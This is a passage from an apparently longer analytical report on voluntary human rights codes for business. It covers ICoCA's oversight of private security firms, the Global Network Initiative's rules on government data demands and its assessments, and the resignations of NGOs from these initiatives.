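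Most of this checking concerns policies and paperwork. ICoCA staff do travel, but the association carried out what it calls its first field-based review only in December 2024, eleven years after its launch, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN human rights experts had written in April 2024 about alleged abuses there, and their letter mentioned the certified firm that guards the mine. ICoCA's reviewers interviewed guards, mine managers, police, local officials and residents. They found no credible evidence that the firm had taken part in abuses, and sent a detailed report to the firm and to Barrick.

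The result is weak evidence of whether people near the mine are safe, because the review did not investigate the public security forces. It would not have covered a villager injured by the police. ICoCA can send inspectors but covers only the private guards. Companies' dealings with the police come under the Voluntary Principles, which have no inspectors.

When someone complains about a member firm, ICoCA's staff first point them to a grievance procedure, often the firm's own, that might provide a remedy. If the person says the procedure is unfair, out of reach or unable to help, the staff review it and can offer to mediate. ICoCA cannot impose a remedy, but its board can suspend or expel a firm that does not cooperate in good faith.

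ICoCA's annual report says it received nine complaints against security firms in 2025 and turned away nine more because they concerned other kinds of company. Nine is very few for 177 firms working in 106 countries and sea areas. It seems more likely that most people who meet an armed guard have never heard of ICoCA than that there were few abuses. The report also lists seven active compliance concerns and no terminations of membership.

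However, a quarterly update from ICoCA (2025) records two terminations between July and September of that year. The annual figure appears in a summary of monitoring and complaints, so it probably counts only expulsions for misconduct. The two firms may have lost their membership for another reason, such as unpaid fees, but ICoCA has not given the reasons. The summary has no line for suspensions.

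### Which buyers insist on membership

Expulsion from most codes causes a company some embarrassment, but a firm expelled from ICoCA can also lose customers. That happens only where customers care about membership, and their requirements vary a good deal.

The State Department's requirement is the strictest. In 2013 it said it expected to make membership a condition of bidding for its next round of embassy protection contracts, provided enough of the industry joined the new association, ICoCA, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct into Worldwide Protective Services*. The U.S. Department of State's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)* (2020), a notice for contracts worth up to $15 billion over as long as ten years, put this into effect by requiring bidders to supply a letter from ICoCA showing they were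 members in good standing. Any subcontractor providing security also had to be a member.

| Buyer or state | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department, for protecting diplomats in high-threat areas | A letter that the bidder is "a member or transitional member in good standing" | Condition of bidding |
| US Defense Department | Membership counts as a sign that a firm complies with the code | A factor in procurement |
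| Switzerland, as the firm's home state | Firms "must become signatories" to the code | Law, in force since 2015 |
| Switzerland, as a buyer | Federal authorities must ensure that their contractors comply with the code | Law |
| UK and United Nations | Membership or affiliation "required or preferred" | Unclear which |
| East African Crude Oil Pipeline | All security companies on the project must be members | Condition set by a private client |

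The State Department lets a transitional ICoCA member bid before any auditor has certified it, provided it confirms in writing that it complies with PSC-1, although ICoCA describes certification as mandatory in a case study. ICoCA also names four firms there, including DynCorp, that were not members and did not have their contracts renewed. It does not show that they lost the work because they were not members, and it acknowledges that some other firms won places on the programme before joining. Two of those, Acuity and Sallyport, have been certified since 2022, after the third round of contracts had begun. ICoCA infers that they joined to meet the contract terms, which seems right.

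The rule also covers only part of what the US government buys. Susan Benda, a US legal adviser who sat on ICoCA's board, explains in *Why does the United States actively support and participate in ICoCA?* that the rule applies to missions in certain areas of heightened threat. In 2014, the Defense Department told ICoCA only that it would recognise membership as an indicator of compliance.

Switzerland put its requirement into law with the *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad*, which parliament passed a week after ICoCA's launch. Article 7 obliges firms to sign the 2010 code and does not mention ICoCA. The Council of Europe's *Federal Law on Private Security Provision Abroad (LPSP) and its Ordinance (OPSP)* describes this as a duty to join ICoCA, as does ICoCA itself, so people appear to read it that way in practice.

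The Swiss law goes further than the code by covering what the customer will do with the service. A firm based in Switzerland must notify the government before it works abroad, including when it works for foreign armed forces or in intelligence. Officials have 14 days to review the notice, and they open a fuller review if something looks wrong. The firm may not take a direct part in hostilities or sell to anyone it has reason to believe will use the service in connection with serious human rights violations, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad (PSSA)*. No Swiss firm can therefore win such a contract by dropping its scruples, but a firm from another country can.

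ICoCA (2020) listed the UN and the UK among organisations and governments whose bidding processes "required or preferred" membership. The list does not separate those that required it from those that preferred it, a difference that matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to join.

### What happens where the buyer doesn't ask

Before 2023, four ICoCA firms operated in Uganda, all of them international. By 2025 there were ten. ICoCA's staff attributed the increase mainly to the crude oil pipeline, because every security company working on it has to be a member. Growth elsewhere has similar causes. Clients in Iraq and Somalia increasingly ask for certification in their tenders, and the secretariat told the board in April 2026 that clients drive about 90% of market demand.

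Firms have less reason to join ICoCA or get certified when clients don't ask for it. Some affiliates stay at the lowest level because they lack the means to get certified, and others because their market does not demand it. ICoCA has no power over firms that don't join. It also can do little to create demand among governments. It had three member governments in 2017 and ten in April 2026, after Belize and Panama joined, and the board acknowledges in its minutes that years of effort have brought limited results.

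EITI removes the penalty for being the only company to publish, but it gives companies no new reason to care how the state behaves. The State Department's rule makes good standing in ICoCA worth money, which is a much stronger incentive than the threat of a bad report. That incentive depends on the buyer wanting its suppliers to have limits, so it would do nothing against a buyer that wants them removed, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

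### How a government can still get out

EITI's rules bind a state only while it stays in. Azerbaijan left after being suspended and the United States left without being suspended, and in both cases EITI could do little more than express regret. A government that stays in can still leave a payment out of its report if the company does the same.

A state that buys security has more ways to avoid the code, some of which need no announcement. It can drop the requirement from its next tender, or use its own soldiers or police, whom ICoCA does not cover. It can hire a certified firm that subcontracts the work to a smaller one, and the April 2026 minutes list oversight of such subcontractors as something ICoCA needs to strengthen. It can also hire firms with no ties to the code. Russia, which used the Wagner Group as a fighting force in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, is not a member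 of ICoCA.

A government can also undo the consequences for individual guards. A US jury convicted four Blackwater guards in 2014 over the killings in Nisour Square, and President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. The State Department's membership rule was still in force, but it governs which firms may bid and does not affect pardons.

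## 2006 to 2012: internet companies agree rules on government demands

The codes on oil revenues and armed guards needed governments as members. When internet companies and human rights groups wrote the next code, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), they kept governments out because they wanted help resisting government orders.

The case of Shi Tao, an editor at a business newspaper in the Chinese city of Changsha, prompted the effort to agree rules. In April 2004 he used his Yahoo account to send an unsigned email to a website editor in the United States. It described how the local propaganda department wanted his newspaper to cover Falun Gong, an outlawed spiritual movement, and the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Shi Tao*, the state secrets agency classified the email's contents only afterwards. In April 2005 a court sentenced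 him to ten years in prison.

Yahoo had helped the police identify him. *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, 2005) quotes the part of the verdict that cites information from Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary. This information tied an internet address, at 11:32 p.m. on 20 April 2004, to the newspaper's phone number and street address. Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, answered that the company had received a legal order and that "we have to comply with local law". He added that the authorities do not tell Yahoo why they want the information. Journalist groups and scholars pointed out that outsiders did not know what kind of order it was, or how Yahoo had decided that it was legal.

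### From the hearing to the launch

On 15 February 2006, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives questioned Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and the network equipment maker Cisco. The opening statement by Chris Smith, the New Jersey Republican who chaired the hearing, is in the House Committee on International Relations' *The Internet in China* (2006). Besides Shi Tao, he named a second Yahoo user, Li Zhi, whom a court had sentenced to eight years in prison in 2003. He said Microsoft had closed Zhao Jing's blog in December 2005 after an informal request from the Chinese government, and had done so for readers everywhere, not only in China. Google had just opened Google.cn, a Chinese search engine that left out politically sensitive results. Cisco had sold China equipment for filtering the internet.

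A congressman asked Google's Elliot Schrage how the company knew what to block in China. Schrage replied that Google had studied, among other things, what its competitors and the Chinese authorities already filtered, according to Newswatch's *Internet giants face the music for China collusion* (2006). So Google was partly guessing what the state wanted removed.

Radio Free Asia's *U.S. Legislators Take Aim at Internet Firms in China* (2006) reported that the companies asked for guidance on how to operate in China. Smith wanted them to write a code of conduct, and mentioned the Sullivan Principles, which had set standards for companies in apartheid South Africa. He also announced a bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, which Congress never passed.

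Talks on a code had already begun, with the first meetings in late 2005, according to Michael Samway, then a Yahoo lawyer. In *A Journey of Trust and Making Common Cause* (2018), Samway recalls that the companies distrusted each other as well as the human rights groups. Formal negotiations with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo started in January 2007. Amnesty International took part but said it would keep campaigning against companies that colluded with governments and keep supporting the proposed US legislation. The talks survived several withdrawals and Microsoft's attempt to buy Yahoo. Yahoo meanwhile settled a US lawsuit over Shi Tao's case in November 2007, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Shi Tao*.

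The Global Network Initiative (GNI) launched on 28 October 2008 with the three companies and a group of NGOs, investors and academics. Each company promised $100,000 a year for the first two years, according to GNI's launch *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Two of the best-known human rights groups in the talks would not sign. Reporters Without Borders withdrew after almost two years and gave its reasons in *Why Reporters Without Borders does not support the Global Principles* (2008). Amnesty found the final texts "not yet strong enough" to endorse and complained that it had repeatedly raised the same weaknesses during the talks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, stayed in but published a list of gaps, one of which matters in the example below.

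### What the companies signed

GNI's Principles cover freedom of expression and privacy. Under the Principles, a government may restrict these rights only in narrow circumstances, such as to protect national security or public order, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. When a government demands more than international standards allow, the company has to "respect and work to protect" users' rights.

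The Global Network Initiative's original *Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy*, from 2008, worded the commitment more strongly, as "respect and protect" without "work to". The current text, *The GNI Principles*, also adds a note that companies do not take on the state's duty to protect human rights. Another addition states that companies should comply with all applicable laws and, where those laws fall short of international standards, honour human rights "to the greatest extent possible". Members therefore do not promise to refuse a lawful order.

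The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* turn this into procedures. A company's board has to oversee its human rights work, and staff who are likely to receive demands need training and a way to refer hard cases to senior managers. The company should carry out a human rights impact assessment if a first check shows that users' rights may be at risk, for example because it is entering a repressive country or launching a new product. The rest of the guidelines mostly cover what to do when a demand arrives.

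### One demand, step by step

Suppose someone with an anonymous email account has leaked a memo about deaths in a state hospital. A police officer phones the email provider's local office and asks for everything it holds on the account and the names of everyone who has written to it.

The company should ask for a written demand that explains the legal basis and gives the name of the agency, along with the name, title and signature of the official who authorised it. A spoken demand is acceptable in an emergency or where local law permits, but the company should keep a record of it.

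Next, the company checks whether the police have followed their own country's procedures. If the law requires a judge's approval and the police do not have it, the company should insist that they get it. A sufficiently senior manager has to oversee and sign off the company's procedures, which should make it harder for the police to succeed by pressuring a junior employee.

If the police return with a valid order, the company should read it as narrowly as it can. If the order names one account, the company can hand over that account's registration details and leave out the people who wrote to it. It may also hand over data only on users inside the country.

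But complying with the order would still expose someone who told the public about deaths in a hospital. The order is lawful locally but probably breaches international standards, and the guidelines leave much more to the company's judgement in such cases. "In appropriate cases and circumstances", the company should ask the officials to clarify or change the order, seek help from other authorities, international bodies or NGOs, and challenge the government in court. The drafters thought it neither practical nor desirable to fight every case, so the company may choose cases based on the chance of success, the cost, the severity of the case and whether it is part of a larger trend.

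GNI's guidelines require a company that blocks content for a government to give users clear and prompt notice, including the reason and the authority responsible. When a company hands over personal data, it only has to publish the relevant laws and its general policy, so the account holder may never find out. EFF pointed out this gap at the launch, and it remains. GNI's assessors now ask companies how and when they tell users about disclosures, but no specific guideline requires companies to tell them.

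The company keeps a record of the demand, which an assessor may later read. If the company challenges the demand in court and loses, it either hands over the data or leaves the country. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) takes no position on which, and *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* explains that GNI does not dictate whether companies enter or exit a country.

These steps would have caught some of the conduct Congress criticized in 2006. Microsoft closed a blog worldwide after an informal request, but the guidelines call for a written demand and a narrow reading of the government's jurisdiction. Google's guesswork would also be hard to defend, since nobody can check the legal basis of an order the government has not given.

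Shi Tao's case is more difficult. If Yahoo received a proper legal order about one account, as Yang maintained, the order could have passed the tests that demands be written, lawful and narrow. A challenge to a state secrets case in a Chinese court would almost certainly have failed. The rules that might have helped him apply much earlier, when a company assesses the risk of storing personal data in a country and decides what to offer there. An email service whose records the Chinese police could not reach would have protected him far better than reading the order carefully. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ joins launch of Global Network Initiative* (2008) conceded that the new code could not guarantee "no more Shi Taos".

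### Whom the rules protect, and where they weaken

GNI defines a user as anyone using a publicly available electronic communications service, with or without a subscription. This definition is broad for email and search, but it doesn't obviously include a person whose face a police camera records or whose name an official types into a database.

The definition also matters for companies that sell to governments. A person on a state-run network built with an American company's routers is a user of that network, but the company will probably never receive a demand about her. Most of the rules are about demands. Cisco, the fourth company at the 2006 hearing, was not a founder of GNI.

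GNI opposed one government sale in early 2012, when Pakistan's government invited bids for a filtering system that could block up to 50 million web addresses. GNI publicly encouraged companies not to respond, according to the Global Network Initiative's *2011 Annual Report* (2012). EFF credits a campaign led by the Pakistani group Bolo Bhi with securing commitments from Silicon Valley firms not to bid. So companies can publicly refuse a government customer, at least when a campaign is watching and the sale is plainly for censorship. But GNI's documents contained no rule against bidding, and a firm outside GNI had no reason to follow its advice. Websense, a web security company that joined GNI in December 2011, had its own rule against selling to governments that censor, or to internet providers that censor on a government's behalf, with exceptions for blocking child pornography and for keeping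 minors away from pornography.

The rules are also weaker when a company does not run the business itself. A member must follow the Principles wherever it has "operational control", meaning the power to direct an organisation's management and policies. Elsewhere it must only make "best efforts", or reasonable steps in good faith, to get its partners to follow them. Yahoo had handed its Chinese business to Alibaba in 2005 in return for a stake of about 40%, so when GNI launched, Yahoo probably had to make only best efforts to get that business to follow the Principles.

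### How GNI checks a company

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has revised its assessment procedure several times. The current version is in its *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). A company assesses itself after its first year of membership and presents the result to GNI's board for information. Independent assessments follow every two to three years.

GNI's accountability committee accredits the assessors, who must show experience of human rights and assessment work, attend training, and renew their accreditation every two years. Since the company picks and pays its assessor, assessors have a commercial reason not to be too harsh. GNI's *Assessment FAQ* sets out the main protections, which are a disclosure form, a limit on gifts, and a rule that for 12 months after an assessment the assessor may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. The company can still hire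 the same firm for its next assessment.

The assessment starts with a process review, a long questionnaire about the company's internal systems. It covers, for example, who on the board receives human rights reports, when staff must escalate a problem, and how the company decides that a country needs a full impact assessment. The company may draft most of the answers. The assessor then verifies them through documents and interviews and remains responsible for the report.

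The assessor also examines cases, usually eight, to see whether the company follows its own procedures. Four should be specific government demands, split between expression and privacy, and at least two should show how due diligence affected a decision. GNI wants the mix to include demands the company rejected or fought. Equipment makers rarely receive demands, so GNI encourages them to present cases on how they vet customers, especially governments, before a sale. This brings sales to governments into the assessment, though the underlying Principles contain little about them.

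The company strongly influences the choice of cases. GNI's NGOs, investors and academics first list the cases they would like to see for that company and discuss the list with the company and the assessor. The company also suggests cases. The assessor then proposes a list and agrees the final version with the company. A company can therefore keep an embarrassing case out, but the assessor must name any omitted case that the NGOs, investors and academics recommended, and explain why it was left out. The board then knows which omissions to ask about, though it may not get answers.

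The company can withhold information from the assessor when the law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal advice, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. The exception for legal advice is awkward because a company's lawyers usually write down the reasons for its decision on whether to fight an order, and attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold those papers. The assessor must report whether it had enough access and comment on any case where missing information materially affected its work.

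The company sees the draft report twice and can remove confidential material each time. Lawyers then check it for antitrust problems, since members compete with each other. A task force from the accountability committee has three weeks to read the report through a secure portal, but cannot print or download it. The task force then meets the company and the assessor for at least an hour, but its members may not ask questions designed to draw out what the company has removed.

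The task force votes on whether the company is trying in good faith to put the Principles into practice and is improving. It needs the same majorities as the board, and the company under review does not vote. The board makes the final finding. Both look at the company's whole record over the period, allow for its size and type of business, and give weight to how it has dealt with earlier recommendations. A company may reject a recommendation if it explains why.

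If an assessment finds a problem, the company has to write a plan to fix it and report on progress. The board can also put the company under special review for 120 days, extend the review, and eventually end the company's membership.

A favourable finding therefore concerns a company's effort and direction, and a company could receive one despite making a single terrible disclosure. GNI acknowledges in its FAQ that the board cannot establish whether a company acted properly on each of the thousands of government requests it receives every year. Reviewing eight cases that the company has agreed to is a useful test of whether staff use the procedures in practice, but it can't show how often they do.

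GNI publishes the board's finding on each company, with a summary of the cases and lessons. A company can keep any non-public information out of that report. Each company must tell the public about the outcome within six months, in a format it chooses. GNI instructs companies to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass", but GNI itself used "Compliant" in the headline of its January 2014 announcement, *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014).

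### The first assessments

The first cycle was much more limited. GNI planned three phases: self-reporting by the companies until the end of 2010, a review of their internal systems in 2011, and a review of actual cases from 2012. In the second phase, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had their first outside assessments, which ran through 2011 and into early 2012.

GNI had not yet accredited any assessors. Each company appointed its own, using criteria the board had approved. The three assessors were the law firm Foley Hoag and the accounting firms KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. Each worked from a confidential report written by the company it was assessing, and examined areas such as board oversight, impact assessments, training, and procedures for government demands. GNI stressed that these were not audits, and the assessors did not issue an opinion on any company.

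The results were fairly encouraging. All three companies had processes for reviewing government demands, overseen by senior managers, and were carrying out impact assessments and training staff. They had started to apply the Principles to partners and suppliers, but only in relationships that began after GNI was founded. The assessors recommended, among other things, that companies write down how they conduct impact assessments, check whether their training works, and look at vendors with older contracts.

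The last of these recommendations shows that the assessors found gaps, and the companies probably would not have received such specific advice if they had invented their systems for show. But the assessors examined no individual demands, so although they could confirm that Yahoo had a procedure by 2011, they had no evidence on whether its staff would follow it if the police asked about another user like Shi Tao.

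The companies also limited what others could see. The law barred them from disclosing some information, and they withheld more to protect legal privilege and trade secrets. GNI's executive director and chair received the assessors' reports, but the rest of the board received redacted versions for its meeting on 16 February 2012. The board found the assessments "rigorous and credible" and asked for clearer guidance on what future reports should contain. Its judgement carries some weight because NGOs with reputations to protect sat on the board, but they were judging documents from which the companies had removed material.

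At its launch, GNI had promised that its annual reports would include an assessment of each company's compliance, but the 2012 report gave the public one set of findings for all three companies, without identifying which company had received which recommendation. EFF complained that the companies had handpicked their assessors and that the exercise would make nothing new public, though it also thought they deserved credit for opening their books. When Global Network Initiative (2012) announced the results, Rebecca MacKinnon, a GNI board member, called the companies "far from perfect" and said the point was to help them improve.

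| | First assessments, 2011–2012 | Toolkit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Each company appointed a firm that met GNI's criteria | Each company picks from firms that GNI has accredited |
| What they examine | Internal systems | Internal systems and usually eight cases |
| Who reviews the reports | The board, from redacted versions | A task force, then the board, after the company has removed confidential material |
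| Judgement on each company | None | Good-faith finding |
| What GNI publishes | Joint findings for three companies | A finding for each company, with cases mostly anonymous |
| Timing | All companies together | Companies take turns in three groups |

The largest improvement came in the next cycle, which was the first to examine cases and led to the good-faith findings of January 2014. The 2024 changes mainly help GNI handle more members, because the board no longer has to hold every review meeting. Companies can now also present a difficult case to the accountability committee while it is still recent, and get advice before the formal assessment.

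By the end of 2011 GNI had five member companies, and only the three founders were large. Samway wrote in 2018 that too many medium-sized and large technology companies still refused to join because they would have to undergo the assessment. They stayed out even though a member can choose its assessor, agree on the cases and edit the report.

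## 2013 to 2016: why human rights groups left

A company that joins a code can tell its critics that human rights groups help run it, but this is worth something only while the groups stay. Between April 2013 and February 2016, four well-known members resigned. Oxfam America and Amnesty International left the Voluntary Principles, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and a human rights centre at New York University's business school left the Global Network Initiative (GNI). They objected to how the codes worked in practice and, in EFF's case, to what the US government had done to GNI's code. None of them rejected the text of the code it was leaving.

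### Oxfam America and Amnesty International leave the Voluntary Principles

Oxfam America left first, in April 2013. In *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative* (2013), it blamed "the lack of meaningful progress in independent assurance" after more than ten years of discussion. Oxfam thought membership should depend on independent assurance, which means that someone other than the company checks whether it keeps its commitments. It praised some companies for developing performance indicators, but this work was "on the margins" of the initiative, and no other company had to use the indicators.

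Oxfam's complaint about Newmont's Yanacocha mine had led to an independent review and published criticism, but only because Newmont agreed to take part.

Amnesty International gave notice on 29 May 2013 and explained its decision in a public statement five days later (Amnesty International, 2013). It had helped to write the principles and still thought they gave companies a solid framework for human rights due diligence. But it had worried "for some years" that the initiative had no robust way of holding member companies to account. Both groups had signed the NGOs' joint statement of 2006, which asked for reporting guidelines and investigative panels by 2007 at the latest. They left about six years after that deadline.

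Oxfam urged the remaining members to adopt independent assurance. Amnesty no longer believed that membership would help it hold companies to account, and said it would instead promote mandatory due diligence for oil, gas and mining companies.

The members' own reports suggest that the objection was fair. According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Summary of Implementation Efforts During 2013*, one company had recently hired an external social auditor to review selected sites, and another regularly used an outside assessor. A third measured itself against indicators from an unofficial group of volunteers, found gaps and began to close them. So outside checks were practical. An assessor could read a mine's incident log, ask the security manager what happened after each entry, and interview people in the nearest village. But members had never agreed to require outside assessments of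 every company. Legal risk is a likely reason, because some companies had already faced lawsuits over abuses by their guards, and an outside report on a bad site would help the plaintiffs.

One of those outside assessments found that the risk of abuse by security forces was low at most of the company's sites. At some sites it stayed higher even though the company complied well with the principles, especially where the rule of law and the public security forces were weak. Independent assurance could not fix this. An assessor can find out whether a company vetted the soldiers, trained them and reported their abuses, but can only record it if the soldiers shoot anyway. Still, a company that reported only on its own compliance could have left out the risk that remained.

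The members who stayed defended the initiative in general terms. The US Department of State's *2013 Annual Report of the Government of the United States of America* (2014) called it "a benchmark for responsible business practice". That may be true of the standard, which Oxfam and Amnesty did not dispute, but they wanted to know who checked whether companies met it.

### Verification without an outside verifier

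The initiative did respond in the end. Its members held two strategic retreats in 2013, and at their annual meeting in London in March 2015 they launched "verification frameworks", according to the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Chair of the Voluntary Principles* (2015). The rules for companies are in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Verification Framework* (2019), and a company goes through these steps:

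1. It chooses its own performance indicators. The initiative encourages it to consider six areas: its commitments as a member, risk assessment, public security, private security, handling of allegations, and dealings with outsiders.
2. It decides which sites to look at. The sample should be representative, which "may" mean including some of the problem sites.
3. It describes its method and findings in its annual report to the other members. It can also publish the report, and may change it first.
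4. It presents its results to other members. A few volunteers do this at the annual meeting. The others get an hour online with a working group: 15 minutes to present, 15 minutes to answer members who have reviewed the case, and up to 30 minutes of open questions.

The last step was a real improvement for the NGOs that remained, because they could now question a company about its report instead of only reading it. But the company still picks the measures and the sites, and no outside assessor is involved. A company could report how many guards it had trained, leave out a site where police shot two people, and still have followed every step.

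Verification was also not binding at first. The initiative marked four of the six parts of its accountability system as mandatory, but verification was not among them. That changed with the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation and Accountability Criteria* (2022), under which every member is expected to prepare and give a verification presentation, with expulsion as a possible sanction. Members do not have to pass any assessment, however. Under the same rules, a company files a full report only once every three years and reports material changes in between.

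In December 2025 the initiative's board approved a new version of the framework for its NGO members, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *NGO Pillar Accountability (Formerly Verification) Framework* (2026). The board renamed verification "implementation review". The new name is more accurate, because reviews in which NGOs select their own indicators never verified very much. NGOs still select those indicators and decide whether to publish their reports.

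### EFF and the orders nobody could discuss

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed programmes called PRISM and BULLRUN. Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative* cites press reports that the US government used these programmes to collect users' communications from companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and to work with companies, or force them, to decrypt secure messages. Most of the requests came with gag orders, which barred the companies from even acknowledging them. All four companies were members of GNI.

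EFF (2013) resigned from GNI by letter on 10 October. It argued that GNI's most important work was producing an honest audit of how companies treat users' privacy and free expression. This required companies to speak frankly to the NGOs, investors and academics in GNI, and every member should be able to stand behind what GNI published. The Snowden documents showed that companies could not talk about secret orders from the US government, and that the government had interfered with their security practices. EFF said it could therefore no longer endorse joint statements that relied on what companies had told it about the security of their products. It did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would find the weaknesses that a government creates in secret.

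Suppose that two email providers belong to GNI, and that a secret order has forced one of them to weaken its encryption. An assessor asks both about national security orders. The first provider's lawyers are not allowed to answer. The second provider has received no such order, but if it said so, the assessor could infer from the first provider's silence that it had, and in any case the law barred companies from disclosing anything about such requests. The assessor therefore writes the same paragraph about both. A better questionnaire, a stricter assessor or a larger sample of cases would not change that, because the people who have the missing information would break the law by sharing it.

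The problem extended to GNI's ordinary work. When GNI issued a statement on email security, a company representative in the drafting group might know that part of it was false but be unable to say so, and the NGOs would sign it in good faith. EFF had more to lose from this than most members because its reputation depends heavily on its technical judgement.

EFF praised GNI's achievements. It said trust between internet companies and human rights groups had been at an all-time low in 2006, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data on Shi Tao. Companies had since become more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance, "thanks in great part to initiatives like the GNI". Many now published reports on the government requests they received, and GNI members dealt faster with human rights cases on their own services. They had done this without regulation. In a press release, EFF also listed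 work it had done with other members, such as organising opposition to a British surveillance bill, and said it would keep advising GNI from outside.

### How GNI and the remaining members answered

GNI did not dispute EFF's main point. According to Computerworld, it replied by email that the secret orders showed how government secrecy constrains companies, and that this made GNI's work more important than ever. It added that it was growing and had just admitted six new members and observers, including LinkedIn and the writers' group PEN American Center.

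Three months later, on 8 January 2014, GNI published the first assessments to examine actual cases, covering Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. In *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant* (2014), it publicly acknowledged that nobody could assess how the companies responded to US national security requests, because US law prohibited the companies from disclosing any information about them. The assessors covered the companies' other dealings with governments, and some of their findings were useful. In one case a government asked a company to block search results for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, got no reply, and left the results up.

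Human Rights Watch (2014) stayed in GNI. It called the assessments an important milestone "even if limited in scope", and argued that an assessor could still learn something about a company under a gag order by looking at whether it had challenged excessive secrecy or overbroad orders, protected its services by technical means, and lobbied for changes to surveillance law.

Lobbying is the weakest of the three tests. It is public, but it takes little effort, and a company can lobby against a law while obeying it generously. Court challenges would be better evidence, but some companies had not disclosed whether they had filed any, and a gag order can cover the challenge itself. Technical protection is the most useful test, because independent engineers can often check whether a provider is able to read its customers' messages, and a provider that cannot read them has little to hand over. But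 BULLRUN reportedly involved attacks on encryption itself, so even that test could miss what worried EFF most.

Human Rights First, another member that stayed, made a more modest case. In *Google, Microsoft, Yahoo Set High Bar with GNI Assessment*, its representative Meg Roggensack compared the three companies with others that endorsed GNI's principles but would not join, and with those that ran their own programmes. She argued that internal assessments will always have gaps, however serious the company is about them. This does not answer EFF's objection, since independent assessments also had a gap. But users still have some reason to prefer a company that outsiders have partly checked to one that nobody has checked.

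The companies were also responsible for some of the missing information. Access Now, a digital rights group outside GNI, wrote in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* that the law kept national security requests from the assessors, but that the companies had withheld other information by claiming attorney-client privilege and trade secrets. The companies had also proposed the cases, choosing from events that only they knew about, and GNI had not revealed which company received which recommendation. Access Now asked for full access to data and staff as far as the law allows, more influence for outsiders over the choice of cases, and recommendations published company by company.

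GNI and its members could have met every one of those requests without any government's permission. GNI later met one in part, by letting its NGOs, investors and academics suggest cases.

### A partial right to publish the numbers

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) had begun to campaign against the gag orders before EFF left. In a June 2013 statement, *Transparency, National Security, and Protecting Rights Online*, it asked the US government to declassify important legal opinions of the secret surveillance court. It also asked lawmakers to consider either limiting how long gags could last or requiring officials to show a court that disclosure would cause harm before they imposed or renewed one. And it wanted governments to report on their own surveillance.

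In July GNI joined companies and advocacy groups in another letter, organised by its member the Center for Democracy & Technology, that called for greater transparency about national security requests (Global Network Initiative, 2013). In September GNI wrote to the 21 governments of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promote internet freedom. The coalition promised more transparency the following April, but in *GNI Reaction to the Recommendations Adopted by the Freedom Online Coalition* (2014), GNI could only express "hope" that the promise covered surveillance.

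Google had also petitioned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in June 2013 for permission to publish totals, and Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook had filed similar motions. On 27 January 2014 the government offered a settlement, and the five companies dropped their cases. The terms are in a letter from the deputy attorney general, filed with the US Department of Justice's *Misc. 13-03 Notice (FISC 2014)* (2014).

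Companies could now report in one of two ways. Both cover national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the secret court issues. The table applies the rules to an invented provider over six months. A "selector" is an identifier such as an email address.

| What the provider received | True number | Published under option one | Published under option two |
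|---|---|---|---|
| Demands in criminal cases | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| National security letters | 12 | 0–999 | 0–249, as a single total with FISA orders |
| FISA orders for the content of messages | 3 | 0–999 | Included in the total above |
| Accounts affected by the letters | 20 | 0–999 | 1,250–1,499, as a single total with selectors |
| Selectors targeted by the FISA orders | 1,400 | 1,000–1,999 | Included in the total above |

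Under option one, the last row shows that FISA orders for content targeted at least 1,000 selectors. It does not show how many orders there were, and a provider that received no letters and no FISA orders would report the same "0–999" in the second and third rows. EFF pointed out that neither option lets a company state that it has received no national security letters.

Companies also had to wait six months before publishing FISA figures, or two years if the government designated an order a "New Capability Order", meaning the first order against a particular product or service. These orders would matter most to someone deciding whether a new messaging service is safe. The government justified the delay by saying that disclosure would reveal the surveillance.

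In Microsoft's *Response to US Government Announcement on Increased Transparency Regarding National Security Orders* (2014), the five companies called the agreement "a very positive step" and asked Congress for more. Facebook (2014) noted that it had previously not been allowed even to acknowledge that it received certain types of request. But according to Common Dreams (2014), the Open Technology Institute, a policy group in Washington, said the deal fell far short of what the July coalition had asked for and that reporting in ranges of a thousand served no security purpose.

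It is hard to say how much credit GNI deserves for this. All five companies in the lawsuits were GNI members or observers by the time of the settlement, and GNI had given them allies among human rights groups. But they also had strong commercial reasons to sue, since the leaks had damaged their customers' trust. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *General Eric Holder on New Reporting Methods for National Security Orders* (2014), the president ordered the change in his speech on intelligence reform earlier that month. The change would probably have happened without GNI.

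Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. The Global Network Initiative (2015) welcomed it as a "critical first step" that ended the bulk collection of phone records and increased oversight of surveillance.

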